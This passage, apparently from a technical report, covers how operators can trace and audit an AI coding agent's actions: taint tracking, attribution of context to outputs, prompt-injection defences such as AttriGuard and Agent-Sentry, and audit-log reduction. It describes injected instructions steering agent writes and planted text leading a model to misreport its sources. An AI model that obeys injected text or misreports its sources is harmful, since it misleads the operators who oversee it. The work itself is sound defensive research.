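T(rax) = T(rbp) ∪ T(rsi) and T(rbx) = T(rbp) ∪ T(rcx),

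where the right-hand sides refer to the labels before the block. During an investigation, PalanTír applies one summary per block instead of a rule for each instruction. It then lines up the system calls in the trace with those in Linux Audit's log, in order, and adds the results to the provenance graph.

PalanTír found every source and effect in all four simulated attacks and reported no false ones. Its analysis took 0.2 to 18 seconds per program. Tracing added an average of 4.5% to the running time of processor benchmarks and 3.7% to that of common Linux programs, with individual results ranging from 1% to 28%. The tracing figures use Linux Audit as the baseline, so they exclude Audit's own overhead.

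Storage is a bigger problem. Tracing a lab student's server for a week produced 98 to 112 GB a day, which would fill a 1 TB disk in about ten days. An operator can delete the traces after analysing them, but then can't answer later questions about the same runs.

PalanTír has other limits that matter for AI agents. It does not analyse machine code that a program generates while running. JavaScript runtimes, including the one inside Claude Code, generate such code, so PalanTír could not fully follow the agent's own process. The advance analysis took from a few seconds to almost an hour per program, and an agent that compiles software creates new programs that would each need it. None of the 15 test programs was a script interpreter such as Python. PalanTír also treats all elements of an array as one location, so it could not separate amounts from addresses if a program kept them in the same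 array.

### Precision and cost compared

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) warn in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors* that published overheads for provenance recorders use benchmarks that can't be compared.

| Method | Precision | Runtime cost | Storage | Main blind spots |
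|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel graph | Any earlier read may affect any later write | About 6% to 18% more time (eAudit, 2024) | 0.5 to 2 GB a day (RAIN's system-call log, 2017) | Everything inside a process |
| Script-level capture | Function calls, variables or cells | No figure for noWorkflow; 5 to 44 times slower at worst for NumPy cells (2025) | Copies of accessed files; grows with loops | Compiled libraries, child processes, branches that didn't run, runs without the recorder |
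| Full information-flow tracking | Bytes | 4 to 20 times slower | Mainly memory for labels | Some implicit flows |
| RAIN (2017) | Whether any byte of one file reached another | 3.22% for processor-heavy programs, up to 50% for heavy file or network use | 2.5 to 4 GB a day | The kernel; some implicit flows |
| PalanTír (2022) | Whether data from one system call reached another | 3.7% to 4.5% on top of Linux Audit | 98 to 112 GB a day until analysis | Code generated at run time, some function calls, some implicit flows |

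Tracking data instruction by instruction may still not tell the operator what they need to know. By default, RAIN would report that data from sales.csv reached report.csv, which is true but doesn't show whether that data included the email addresses. An optional mode records the source of every byte in files that several processes use, with more overhead. For a ten-line script, it takes less work to rule the addresses out by reading the source code, along with proof of which version ran. Replay is more useful when a compiled program did the work or when nobody trusts the script's own record.

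### Data that passes through a remote model

None of these methods can follow data through a model on a provider's servers. The labels on issue.md and the web page end at the outgoing message, and a tracker on the host labels the model's response only with the connection it came from. RAIN treats every remote host as a black box. *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tracks data between machines by keeping labels consistent across hosts, but the provider would have to run the tracker too.

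Without the provider's cooperation, the host can only give the response the labels of everything in the prompt, so fix.py inherits all of them. These labels are no more precise than a list of everything in the context window.

Running the model on the operator's own machine would not make the set smaller. Language models usually run on graphics processors, which RAIN and PalanTír do not trace. Even if a tracker covered them, the model computes each word of its response by arithmetic on all the text before it, so under the rule for computed values every word would carry every label, including those from parts of the prompt that made no difference to the response.

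## Which input in the context window caused a write

A taint tracker on the host can only give a model's response the labels of the whole prompt. To narrow down the source, an operator has to test how the response depended on each part of the prompt. In the worked example, the context window at event 4 contained the operator's request, the agent's standing instructions, issue.md and a web page. The model wrote a script, fix.py, that counts only paid orders, and the operator may want to know which input led to that choice.

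"Caused" can mean four things here.

| Sense | What it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The input was in the prompt for that model call | Read the list of prompt pieces in the agent's log |
| Copied | Text or a value in the write also occurs in the input | Compare the two texts |
| Counterfactually necessary | Without the input, the model would not have requested this write, or would have been much less likely to | Remove the input and run the model again |
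| Reported | The model names the input as its reason | Ask the model |

An input can meet one test and fail another. The web page might contain the same line of code as fix.py, but the model would have written that line from its training anyway. A hidden instruction on the page might be necessary for a write that shares no words with it. None of the four senses shows that the input was a good reason for the write. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing.

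### Removing documents: the arithmetic

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests necessity by deleting parts of the context and recalculating the probability of the model's original response. The model processes the shortened context followed by that response, without generating a new one.

Suppose the context contains issue.md, the web page and a README file. In one case, issue.md says to follow the finance team's rule and only the web page states the rule, so the model needs both. In the other, issue.md and the web page each state the rule, so either is enough. The probabilities below for the original write are invented, and the README does not affect them.

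| Documents kept | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| issue.md only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Web page only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 |

There are several ways to turn these probabilities into a score for issue.md:

- **Single text:** use the probability when issue.md is the only document.
- **Leave-one-out:** subtract the probability without issue.md from the probability with everything.
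- **Shapley value:** add the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and average the increase when issue.md arrives. The web page is already there in half of the orders.
- **ContextCite:** convert each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fit a linear model with one weight per document. With all eight combinations of three documents, the weight is the average value with issue.md minus the average without it.

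| Score for issue.md | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Shapley value | (0.09 + 0.80)/2 = 0.445 | (0.89 + 0.05)/2 = 0.47 |
| ContextCite weight | 0 − (−3.40) = 3.40 | 2.57 − (−1.20) = 3.77 |

The web page gets the same scores as issue.md. Single-text scoring understates joint causes, and leave-one-out barely detects redundant ones. The other two methods detect both, but the linear model fits the redundant case poorly. It predicts a probability of about 0.67 when one of the two documents is missing, but the true value is 0.90.

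A real context has too many sentences to test every combination, so ContextCite removes each sentence at random with probability ½ and repeats this, typically 32 times. It then fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most small weights to zero. A response usually depends on few sentences, so a small number of runs can be enough. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The same runs can score any part of the response, so an operator could examine each line of fix.py without further model calls.

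Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the response's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by methods based on attention, gradients or text similarity. In tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the context, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of those test sets had only 20 and 22 examples.

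Random removal works less well when the context repeats itself. If five sentences state the same rule, a run removes all five with probability 1/32. On average, the rule is absent from only one of the 32 runs, and there is a 36% chance that it is absent from none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few runs to check whether the fitted weights predict their results.

### Searching a long context

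Shapley values become expensive as the context grows. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the work by scoring groups of passages before individual ones. To find the K passages that contributed most, their software does the following:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group, for example with Shapley values.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
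4. Split each remaining group in half and score again, until every group is a single passage.

For 200 passages, K = 5 and 20 random orders, estimating Shapley values directly takes 20 × 200 = 4,000 model calls. The group search takes six rounds of at most ten groups, or about 1,200 calls. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of the increases in each Shapley estimate, because when two texts cause an output together, adding one has an effect only if the other is already present. In the example above, this would raise the score for issue.md from 0.445 to 0.80. TracLLM then combines the single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores by taking the highest.

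In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each method returned five passages of 100 words. Precision is the fraction of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the fraction of malicious passages that the method returned.

| Method (2025 test) | Precision | Recall | Time per response |
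|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 s |
| Single text | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 s |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 s |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 s |

Single-text scoring did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time because each copy of the instruction worked on its own. When two planted texts had to work together, single-text scoring's recall fell to 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. An operator could run single-text scoring first, then TracLLM if no single passage explains the write.

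In these tests, the text responsible for the output was known. TracLLM always returns K passages (five here), so when there was only one malicious instruction, its precision was 0.24 even though it found most of the malicious passages (recall 0.93). For an ordinary write, it would still return five passages even if none of them mattered much. Its mathematical guarantee applies when the output requires every text in some set, or when any one of them is enough, but not to mixtures such as issue.md plus either of two web pages.

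### What ablation can miss in an agent session

Ablation tests one model call while keeping the earlier turns fixed. Suppose the web page led the model to write a plan in one turn, and the model followed that plan when it wrote fix.py. Removing the page leaves the plan in the context, so the page may get a low score. The same problem can occur within a single response. Line 3 of fix.py selects paid orders, and line 6 sets the title "Paid orders only". Once the model has written line 3, the title may be likely even without the document that stated the rule. An operator would have to trace line 6 back to line 3, and then line 3 to the document.

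Paraphrase is another difficulty, because ContextCite measures the probability of the exact text and a model can write the same program in many ways. Removing a page might make this version of fix.py much less likely while leaving the model just as likely to write an equivalent script with different variable names. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, such as when "it" then refers to something else.

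If the operator can reach the model only through a provider's interface, the probability of a chosen response may not be available. TracLLM can instead generate a new response for each shortened context and compare it with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. For GPT-4o-mini, this method found the two cooperating texts in the test above. But BLEU would give a low score to an equivalent script with different wording. Two runs on the same prompt can also differ because models choose words partly at random. The operator would need to rerun the full prompt several times to measure this variation before attributing a difference to a removed document.

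At 32 runs per write, ablation would take 1,600 extra model calls for the 50 writes in the earlier example, so it is more practical for a few suspicious writes than for the whole session.

### Replaying a tool call without outside instructions

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use a counterfactual test to block prompt injection while the agent runs. They compare tool calls by meaning, which reduces the problem of paraphrase. Each time the model proposes a call, AttriGuard works as follows:

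1. It makes several versions of the tool results so far, weakening anything that could act as an instruction while trying to keep the facts that the task needs.
2. It runs the model again on the user's request, these weakened results and the agent's original earlier actions. Keeping those actions prevents the second run from drifting away from the first for harmless reasons.
3. It checks whether the model proposes essentially the same call, allowing for small differences in wording.
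4. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats it as a product of outside instructions and blocks it.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four models and two benchmarks. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, useful performance fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. When attackers could observe the defence and optimise against it, 6.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences. He and colleagues do not claim that AttriGuard is provably secure.

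An operator could run a similar test after a session. If the write of fix.py disappeared, something in the outside text had probably directed it, but the operator wouldn't know whether it was issue.md or the web page. If the agent still wrote fix.py, facts from either document could have shaped the script, because the weakened versions keep those facts. The test also reveals little if the operator told the agent to follow whatever instructions are in issue.md. He and colleagues exclude such cases, since the user has already let the file determine the action.

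### Recording sources for each argument

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records sources during the session, so it doesn't have to rerun the model to identify them. It adds fields to each tool's definition that require the model to list where each argument came from and say whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before running the tool.

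The result is a graph whose nodes are the user's prompt u and the tool calls c₁ to cₙ. If the model lists c₂ as a source for the *content* argument of c₃, the graph has an edge from c₂ to c₃ labelled *content*. Sequeira and colleagues use this graph to calculate how many untrusted sources in a row led to an argument. Let s be the argument's set of sources:

depth(s) = the maximum, over the sources c in s, of
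- 0, if c is the user's prompt or a trusted tool;
- 1 + the largest depth among c's own arguments, if c reads untrusted content.

Suppose c₁ reads issue.md because the operator named it, c₂ fetches a page at an address in the issue, and c₃ writes fix.py using the page. If outsiders can edit both the issue and the page, the address has depth 1 and the content of fix.py has depth 1 + 1 = 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an injection has passed through several sources. A coding agent that follows a harmless link in a bug report would produce the same depth, so such a write is worth investigating but does not prove an attack.

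Because the model reports these sources itself, a compromised model could report false ones. The software therefore searches earlier untrusted results for each argument's exact value. This search can expose an email address that the model falsely attributes to the user, but it can't detect a paraphrase. A model that is simply asked for its sources can also be manipulated into misreporting them. In the TracLLM tests, GPT-4o's recall in citing false information fell from 0.88 to 0.50 on one dataset when the planted text included "Do not cite this passage."

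The record is also coarse for file writes. The whole text of fix.py is one argument, so every line shares one set of sources. The graph has no edge for a file's contents either. If the agent saved a web page to notes.txt and read it back later, only the kernel's record would connect the write to the read.

Agent-Sentry uses the graph, along with a list of known values and sometimes a second language model, to decide whether to allow an action. On its developers' own benchmark, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate sessions. The second model handled 3.1% of decisions, taking about 1.2 seconds for each. When the researchers trained Agent-Sentry on that benchmark and tested it on existing ones, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate sessions. These figures don't measure how often the listed sources were correct.

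### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, restrict what untrusted text can affect, so their design partly determines which inputs could have caused a write. According to Sequeira and colleagues, CaMeL works out the expected tool calls and data flows from the user's request alone. A separate, quarantined model handles untrusted content, and the software checks each value's permissions before a tool uses it. FIDES labels data for confidentiality and integrity (whether the source is trustworthy) and enforces rules about where labelled data can go.

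In a design like CaMeL's, a web page can't add a tool call to the plan, because the software sets the plan before anything reads the page. The page can still affect the values that the planned calls use. If the quarantined model read both issue.md and the page, then wrote the text of fix.py, the text would carry both labels, but they would not show which document influenced it.

This separation also limits what the agent can do. Sequeira and colleagues found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, and took 26.6 seconds per session compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry. He and colleagues measured a smaller loss in useful performance, about 20%, and about five times the token use. The two studies used different sessions, but a coding agent would face the same difficulty in either, because it often can't plan a repair until it has read the error message.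 Sequeira and colleagues did not test FIDES.

### Which edge each result justifies

An operator can add these results to a provenance graph, provided that each edge claims no more than its evidence supports.

| Evidence | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|
| The input was in the prompt | The model call used the prompt, and the input was part of it: possible influence |
| A long, distinctive passage appears in both the input and the file, and no other input contains it | A derivation from the input to the file, with the matching passage as evidence |
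| A high score from ContextCite or TracLLM | An estimated influence on that model call, with the score, the method and the model version |
| A call that fails AttriGuard's test | An estimated influence from the outside text as a group to the tool call |
| A source that the model reported | A claim by the AI agent's software, stored separately from observed events |
| A plan that the software fixed before reading outside text | No edge from that text to the choice of tool calls; possible influence on their arguments |

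In PROV, the estimates belong in the separate bundle for uncertain links.

An edge for possible influence should stay in the graph even if its score is low, because the input may be redundant or may have acted through an earlier response. *From Agent Traces to Trust* keeps similar connections as "candidate" links when content could have passed between two items but nobody has established that one supports the other. For the malicious page with 48 later writes, ContextCite could rank those writes with 48 × 32 = 1,536 model calls. The operator could inspect the highest-ranked writes first, but would still have to check the rest.

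## Storage cost and reductions that preserve causality

An operator may discover an AI agent's bad edit weeks after the session, and every search described so far needs the record to still exist. A host that records every process can fill its disk much sooner, so researchers have looked for events they can merge or drop without changing the results of backward and forward tracking.

### How many events a host produces

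Xu, Wu and colleagues reported in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (2016) that an average desktop computer produced more than 1 million events a day, and a server 10 to 100 times as many. A group of 100 computers produced over 200 million events a day, which took up more than 200 GB of database storage, or about 1,000 bytes per event.

Later studies found similar event counts but smaller records. *NodeMerge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) collected 4.17 billion events from 75 hosts over 27 days, or about 2 million events per host per day, at about 320 bytes each. File events made up 90% of the total. *SEAL* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2021) used company logs that averaged about 380 bytes per event. Every 100 hosts produced about 50 GB a day, and the company could keep at most three months of data.

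A busy machine can produce far more than these averages. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a data set with 72 million events from one week, or about 10 million a day.

General-purpose compression such as gzip would shrink these logs, but software would have to decompress them before each search. Keeping a random sample of events is worse, because one wrong dependency can lead to hundreds more after a few steps.

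### When two events can become one

Causality Preserved Reduction (CPR), the method of Xu and colleagues, merges repeated events between the same two nodes. Let a and b be events of the same type from node u to node v, with b the later one. CPR can merge them if both of these conditions hold:

- **Backward:** no event into u overlaps the period from the end of a to the end of b.
- **Forward:** no event out of v overlaps the period from the start of a to the start of b.

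Suppose events a and b both carry data from u to v, and a starts first. If u received something between the two starts, b could have carried it to v but a could not, so backward tracking from a and from b would give different results. If something left v between the two starts, it could have carried data from a but not from b. If neither happens, CPR merges a and b into one event that lasts from the start of a to the end of b.

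In the trace below, a variation on the worked example, the script also reads a file of exchange rates. Each event is treated as instantaneous.

| No. | Second | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | P1 reads sales.csv | sales.csv → P1 |
| 2 | 2 | P1 reads more of sales.csv | sales.csv → P1 |
| 3 | 3 | P1 writes report.csv | P1 → report.csv |
| 4 | 4 | P1 reads rates.csv | rates.csv → P1 |
| 5 | 5 | P1 writes more of report.csv | P1 → report.csv |
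| 6 | 6 | M reads report.csv | report.csv → M |

Events 1 and 2 can merge because nothing enters sales.csv and nothing leaves P1 between seconds 1 and 2. CPR stores them as one read that lasts from second 1 to second 2.

Events 3 and 5 cannot merge, because P1 reads rates.csv at second 4. A merged write from second 3 to second 5 would make the first part of the report appear to depend on exchange rates that P1 had not yet read. The forward condition holds for this pair, since nothing reads report.csv between the two writes. If the mail program M had also read report.csv at second 4, the forward condition would fail too.

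Xu and colleagues tested CPR on a month of data from 31 hosts. With CPR, the same storage could hold 2.27 times as much data on average, and up to 3.4 times as much. They also ran backward searches from 20,000 randomly chosen events, and CPR added no false connections.

Some programs alternate quickly between reads and writes, so few of their events meet both conditions. Xu and colleagues added an approximate variant for these programs. It marks a process as "hot" if it produces more than 20 events in 5 seconds, and treats the process and the files it uses as one group. Only information that enters or leaves the group can then prevent a merge. This variant raised the capacity to as much as 5.6 times the original, or 3.33 times on average, but produced extra connections in 45 of the 20,000 searches (0.2%). Merging everything within fixed 10-second windows produced extra connections in 13.9%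 of searches and saved less space than CPR.

The 0.2% rate may not apply to AI agents. Starting almost any command produces more than 20 events in 5 seconds, so the approximate variant would treat most of an agent's commands as hot and make the order of events inside them unreliable.

### Reductions that use the whole graph

CPR checks only the events next to the two nodes, which limits it when one process sends data to another through a pipe, as P1 does when the AI agent collects its output. In an example from Hossain and colleagues' conference slides, process P writes to a pipe at seconds 2, 4 and 6, and process Q reads from it at seconds 3, 5 and 7. CPR can't merge the first two writes because Q reads between them. But P receives nothing new during this time, so the later writes can't bring Q any influence that the first did not.

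Hossain and colleagues use this idea in a reduction called full dependence preservation. Let the ancestors of a node at a given time be everything that backward tracking would return from it at that time. The reduced graph must give the same results as the original for:

- backward tracking from any node at any time;
- forward tracking from any node, starting at any time when that node gained a new ancestor.

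A file cannot become compromised while nothing flows into it, so the times in between don't matter to someone investigating an attack. In the pipe example, the three writes become one edge and the three reads become another.

Source dependence preservation allows further reduction by requiring only that dependencies on sources be preserved, since investigators usually search forward only from an attack's entry point. Sources are nodes with no incoming edges, such as network connections and files that existed before recording began.

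Checking these conditions directly would require searching a large part of the graph for every event. Hossain and colleagues instead split nodes into versions and skip an edge if the latest version of its starting node already leads to the target. Their software processed close to a million events per second on one laptop core. It applies the reductions only to reads, writes and loads, which make up over 95% of events, and keeps every process start, deletion, rename and permission change.

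On their data, full dependence reduced the number of events by an average factor of 7 and source dependence by 9.2, compared with 1.8 for their own version of CPR. They also proved that full dependence preserves the searches it is designed for. Longer records may shrink further. The presentation reports a 70-fold reduction in a preliminary test on 800 million events from a Linux desktop.

The proof does not cover every search an operator might run. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a search for what depended on a node after second 15 returns three nodes from the original graph but none from the reduced graph, because the reduction had removed the later of two equivalent edges. A search limited to an AI agent's session has a similar time limit.

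### Dead objects, templates and lossless compression

LogGC, a 2013 system from the developers of BEEP, removes records of objects that no longer exist and have no lasting effect. If a compiler creates a temporary file, reads it back and deletes it, and no other process touches it, LogGC can drop all those events. According to Hossain and colleagues, LogGC achieves large reductions only when BEEP's instrumentation divides programs into units.

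Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, point out that network connections are also short-lived, so LogGC may delete evidence that an attacker sent data out.

NodeMerge uses the fact that a program loads much the same files each time it starts. A Perl script, for example, first reads the same eight libraries and settings files. NodeMerge learns such groups from past runs and replaces each group with one node. If a group has s files and appears in f runs, the saving is

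f·s − s − f,

because the software stores the group once and then one event per run. For 100 files and 1,000 runs, 100,000 events become 1,100.

NodeMerge merges only files that nobody has modified since a cut-off date, so it excludes anything an ordinary user has just installed. It dissolves a merged group if someone later writes to one of its files. Merging loses the order of the reads, but Tang and colleagues found that this did not change the results of backward searches from 11,587 random events.

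Winnower (Hassan et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to clusters where many machines run copies of the same container. Each machine summarises its graph as a model of normal behaviour and reports only what the model doesn't cover. This could suit a company that runs hundreds of identical agent sandboxes, but the model leaves out details that differ between copies, such as process IDs.

SEAL compresses the graph without losing information. It replaces all the edges into a node with one edge from a new combined node, and keeps a table of the original nodes. It stores the earliest time and then the differences between neighbouring times, so 80, 71, 84 and 90 become 71, +9, −9, +13 and +6. The combined edge also records its earliest start and latest end, so a search can often skip it without decompressing it. In tests, 89% of searches were faster on the compressed data.

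The reductions below are only roughly comparable because they come from different data sets and some are measured in events, others in bytes. Michael and colleagues reimplemented four methods and tested them on the same logs from an exercise with simulated attacks.

| Method | Developers' result | Test by Michael and colleagues (2020) | What the record loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 2.27 times on average | 1.3 times | Number and timing of repeated events within a merged period |
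| Full dependence | 7 times on average | 6.6 times | Repeated events that add no new ancestor |
| Source dependence | 9.2 times on average | 11.2 times | Events that add no new source, even if they come from a different process |
| LogGC | Up to 77 times | 1.6 times, without BEEP's units | Dead objects, possibly including network connections |
| NodeMerge | 4.2 to 33.7 times, by type of host | Not tested | Order of reads at program start |
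| SEAL | 2.63 times on company logs, 12.94 on logs of a simulated attack | Not tested | Nothing that the recorder logged |

Michael and colleagues also measured how many attack-related events each method kept. In the worst case, only 7.3% remained after a reduction of 93.7%. A low percentage means that much of the detail about the attack was lost, but a search could still find the attack.

### An estimate for AI agent sessions

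The estimate below is for a long coding session of 50 turns. Tang and colleagues found that tools such as Bash and Perl opened an average of 155 files at startup, and that Python, R and Matlab opened an average of 927. The estimate uses those figures and assumes three events per file (open, read or write, close), or four for installed files, because the installer also sets their permissions. The other quantities are assumptions that operators should replace with their own figures.

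| Activity | Assumption | Events |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent's own process | 50 turns with 200 events each | 10,000 |
| Short shell commands | 100 commands, 155 files each | 46,500 |
| Python test runs | 20 runs, 927 files each | 55,620 |
| One dependency install | 20,000 new files | 80,000 |
| Two full builds | 1,000 compiler runs per build, 100 files each | 600,000 |
| Total | | 792,120 |

The session takes up about 250 MB at 320 bytes per event and about 790 MB at 1,000 bytes. Twenty such sessions a day would produce 5 to 16 GB, or 0.5 to 1.4 TB over 90 days. That much storage is affordable for one host, but the 1.4 billion events would be slow to search in an ordinary database. Hossain and colleagues' reduced graph used an average of about 5 bytes of memory per original event. At that rate, all 90 days would fit in about 7 GB.

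The builds and the install account for 86% of the events. Without them, the session would have about 112,000 events and take up 36 MB at the smaller record size. A build starts a new process for almost every source file, and each process loads the compiler's libraries and rereads many of the same headers. An install writes thousands of files one by one.

These patterns are also difficult for CPR and full dependence, which mostly merge repeated events between the same two nodes. They can combine several reads of a header by one compiler process, but not reads by 1,000 different processes. An installer that writes 20,000 files creates 20,000 different pairs of nodes. Even so, in tests by Xu and colleagues, CPR reduced the data from compilers and language interpreters on Linux by a factor of 3.16, or 5.62 with the approximate variant and filters for temporary and special files.

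NodeMerge handles the repeated reads better, and achieved reductions of 11.6 and 15.1 times on two developers' machines. But if each session installs its dependencies in a new sandbox, those files never become old enough to merge. Building the dependencies into the sandbox's base image would avoid both problems.

An operator could also stop recording during installs, but this would be risky because packages can include install scripts, which can change any file the agent's account can write to.

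### Reductions that make changes harder to undo

A reduction can preserve every path in a provenance graph and still lose information an operator needs to undo a session. An investigator needs a path from an attack to its effects, and one edge may be enough to show it, but undoing a session requires every changed object, the order of the changes and, ideally, the tool call behind each one.

If a script writes settings.json at 10:05, 10:15 and 10:25, and nothing else happens to the script or the file, CPR stores one write from 10:05 to 10:25. The log doesn't include file contents, so, as Michael and colleagues note, the merged writes may have carried completely different data. An operator with backups from 10:10 and 10:20 could not tell from the record that they contain different versions.

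CPR should rarely merge an AI agent's writes from different turns, because the agent receives a model response between them, which breaks the backward condition. Full dependence is less safe here because a new response adds no new ancestor if the agent keeps using the same network connection to the model. An agent that writes fix.py, gets a response and rewrites fix.py could therefore leave a single edge, so the second tool call would have no edge of its own to link to.

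Hossain and colleagues also collapse cycles. When a process both reads and writes a file, their software can combine the two into one node and discard later events between them. Agents often edit a file by reading it and writing it back, as A does with the crontab in event 8. The graph would still show that A and the crontab could have influenced each other, but not when A last changed it.

Under source dependence, the reduced graph can omit a process from a file's list of writers. If three processes read the same source and write the same output, the graph may keep only the first write. For example, if two scripts from one session rewrite report.csv and the second adds no new source, an operator would still find the file but might wrongly attribute its current contents to the first script.

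LogGC's rule could be more harmful because a deleted file is a dead object. Michael and colleagues say the rule removes parts of the graph that contain only dead objects. If a short-lived process deleted a spreadsheet that existed before the session, the record of that deletion might qualify for removal, even though the operator wants to reverse the deletion. LogGC checks that no other process used the file, but this would prevent the removal only if the provenance record still showed which processes created or used the spreadsheet.

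LogApprox, a method by Michael and colleagues, substitutes a pattern for the names of similar files that a program normally uses. In their tests, it kept all the events that identified attacks. But the files that an AI agent changes in ordinary work may also look normal, so LogApprox could replace their names with a pattern, and an operator can't tell from a pattern which files to restore.

NodeMerge and SEAL are safer choices, because NodeMerge leaves writes unchanged and SEAL can restore every event. A recorder could also apply CPR or full dependence only to reads, and store each write, creation, deletion, rename and permission change separately. In the estimate, the install and the builds' output files account for about 86,000 of these changes, and the rest of the session might bring the total to 90,000, or 11% of the log. If the remaining 700,000 events shrank by a factor of 7, the log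 would hold about 190,000 events, compared with about 113,000 if everything shrank at that rate. At 320 bytes per event, keeping every change would add about 25 MB per session.

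## Where the host's view ends: network calls and remote effects

Even a record of every event on the host leaves out changes made on another machine. When the AI agent in the worked example pushes a commit (event 9), the host's kernel handles system calls on a socket, and the Git server makes the change. The host's graph has the edge A → G, but no node for the new commit on the server or for anyone who later downloads it.

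### What the kernel records of a remote call

Suppose the push sends 4,812 bytes to port 443 at the address 203.0.113.20 and gets 1,930 bytes back. A recorder that logs system calls with their return values can store these counts along with the process, the address and the time, but the kernel normally receives the request only in encrypted form.

A call to a cloud provider's interface leaves the same kind of record. A request that lists the databases in an account and a request that deletes one could go to the same address and differ in length by a few bytes. The address may not identify the service, since large providers run many services behind shared addresses. A network monitor can often read the server's name, which is usually sent unencrypted when a connection opens, but the name doesn't show what the agent asked the server to do.

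An agent can also send tool calls to a remote tool server, which might open a support ticket or pass the request on to another company. The graph includes the server's process and files if the server runs on the host, but only the connection if it runs elsewhere.

A Git push is one of the easier cases because it leaves evidence on the host. The graph shows which repository files the push read, and after a successful push Git normally updates its local record of the remote branch, where the operator can find the commit's identifier. An agent that made the same change through the Git server's web interface, using a general-purpose download program, would leave no such record.

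Every model call is also a remote call. Probes on the encryption library can recover the prompt and the response, but the computation that leads from issue.md and the web page to a decision to write fix.py runs on the provider's machines.

Some providers also run tools on their own servers. If the model closed a support ticket that way, the host would make no separate connection, and the kernel's record would look the same as for any other model call.

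### One node per connection or one per server

If a recorder represents the remote side with a separate node for each connection, a path that leaves the host never returns. Suppose agent A pushes a commit over connection G, and an hour later a deployment script on the same host downloads it over a new connection, H. The graph contains A → G and H → script but no edge from G to H, so forward tracking from A misses the script and everything it installs.

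Using one node per server address closes this gap, because A → server and server → script form a path in the right order. But it also links every upload to a server with every later download from it. If the host made 40 uploads and then 60 downloads, a search would treat all 2,400 pairs as possible dependencies, and most would be false. The operator needs records from the server to find the real ones.

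### Joining two hosts that both record

If the operator also runs the Git server, a recorder there can capture the other half of event 9. Software can then merge the two graphs, provided that both machines use the same identifier for the connection. In TRACE, Irshad and colleagues achieve this without any communication between the recorders. Each host builds the identifier from the time the connection started and the addresses and ports of both ends. For the push, it might be

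c = (10:10:03, 203.0.113.5:51514, 203.0.113.20:443).

The agent's host records an edge into the network connection c, and the server records an edge from c to the process that receives the commit. The connection's start time helps distinguish it from others because kernels reuse port numbers.

TRACE needs a recorder on both hosts, including the kernel module that supplies the local address and port. Both recorders must also log the same addresses and start time for their records to match. A load balancer that rewrote the addresses would break the match unless someone recorded the translation.

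In the fourth of the team's five attack exercises, an attacker entered one host and used it to connect to a second. TRACE recorded activity on both hosts, but the connection between them was missing from the data. A forward search from the first host would have stopped there, even though TRACE had recorded what the attacker did next on the second. For four other attacks in that exercise, the data lacked the connection that began the attack.

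A successful join also brings in the server's false dependencies. If one long-running server process handles pushes from 200 users, A's push becomes a possible influence on every later download the process serves, unless the operator partitions that process too.

Bates and colleagues designed the authenticated channel in Linux Provenance Modules to protect the identifier from an attacker on the network. Hi-Fi had placed a sequence number in the options field of each outgoing packet, where an attacker could strip it out. Linux Provenance Modules places a digital signature there instead:

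1. Just before a packet leaves, the sending kernel signs its contents and the parts of its header that don't change in transit.
2. As soon as the packet arrives, the receiving kernel checks the signature against a list of public keys.
3. If the check fails, the kernel drops the packet. If it succeeds, the kernel removes the signature and delivers the data, so the programs at either end don't have to change.

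The signature identifies and authenticates the packet, but the provenance records stay on the host that made them, and other machines fetch them when needed. They can't do so if the sending machine is gone, which is likely with disposable sandboxes. Bates and colleagues suggest storing copies on neighbouring machines. In their 2015 tests, each signature took 1.2 milliseconds on average.

Linux Provenance Modules can trace data between two machines only if both run it and have access to a shared system for publishing keys. A host that signs its packets can still exchange them with an ordinary host, but the provenance graph then ends at the connection. The method is practical between an operator's own machines, but much less so with a commercial Git host or cloud provider.

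### Identifiers that travel with a request

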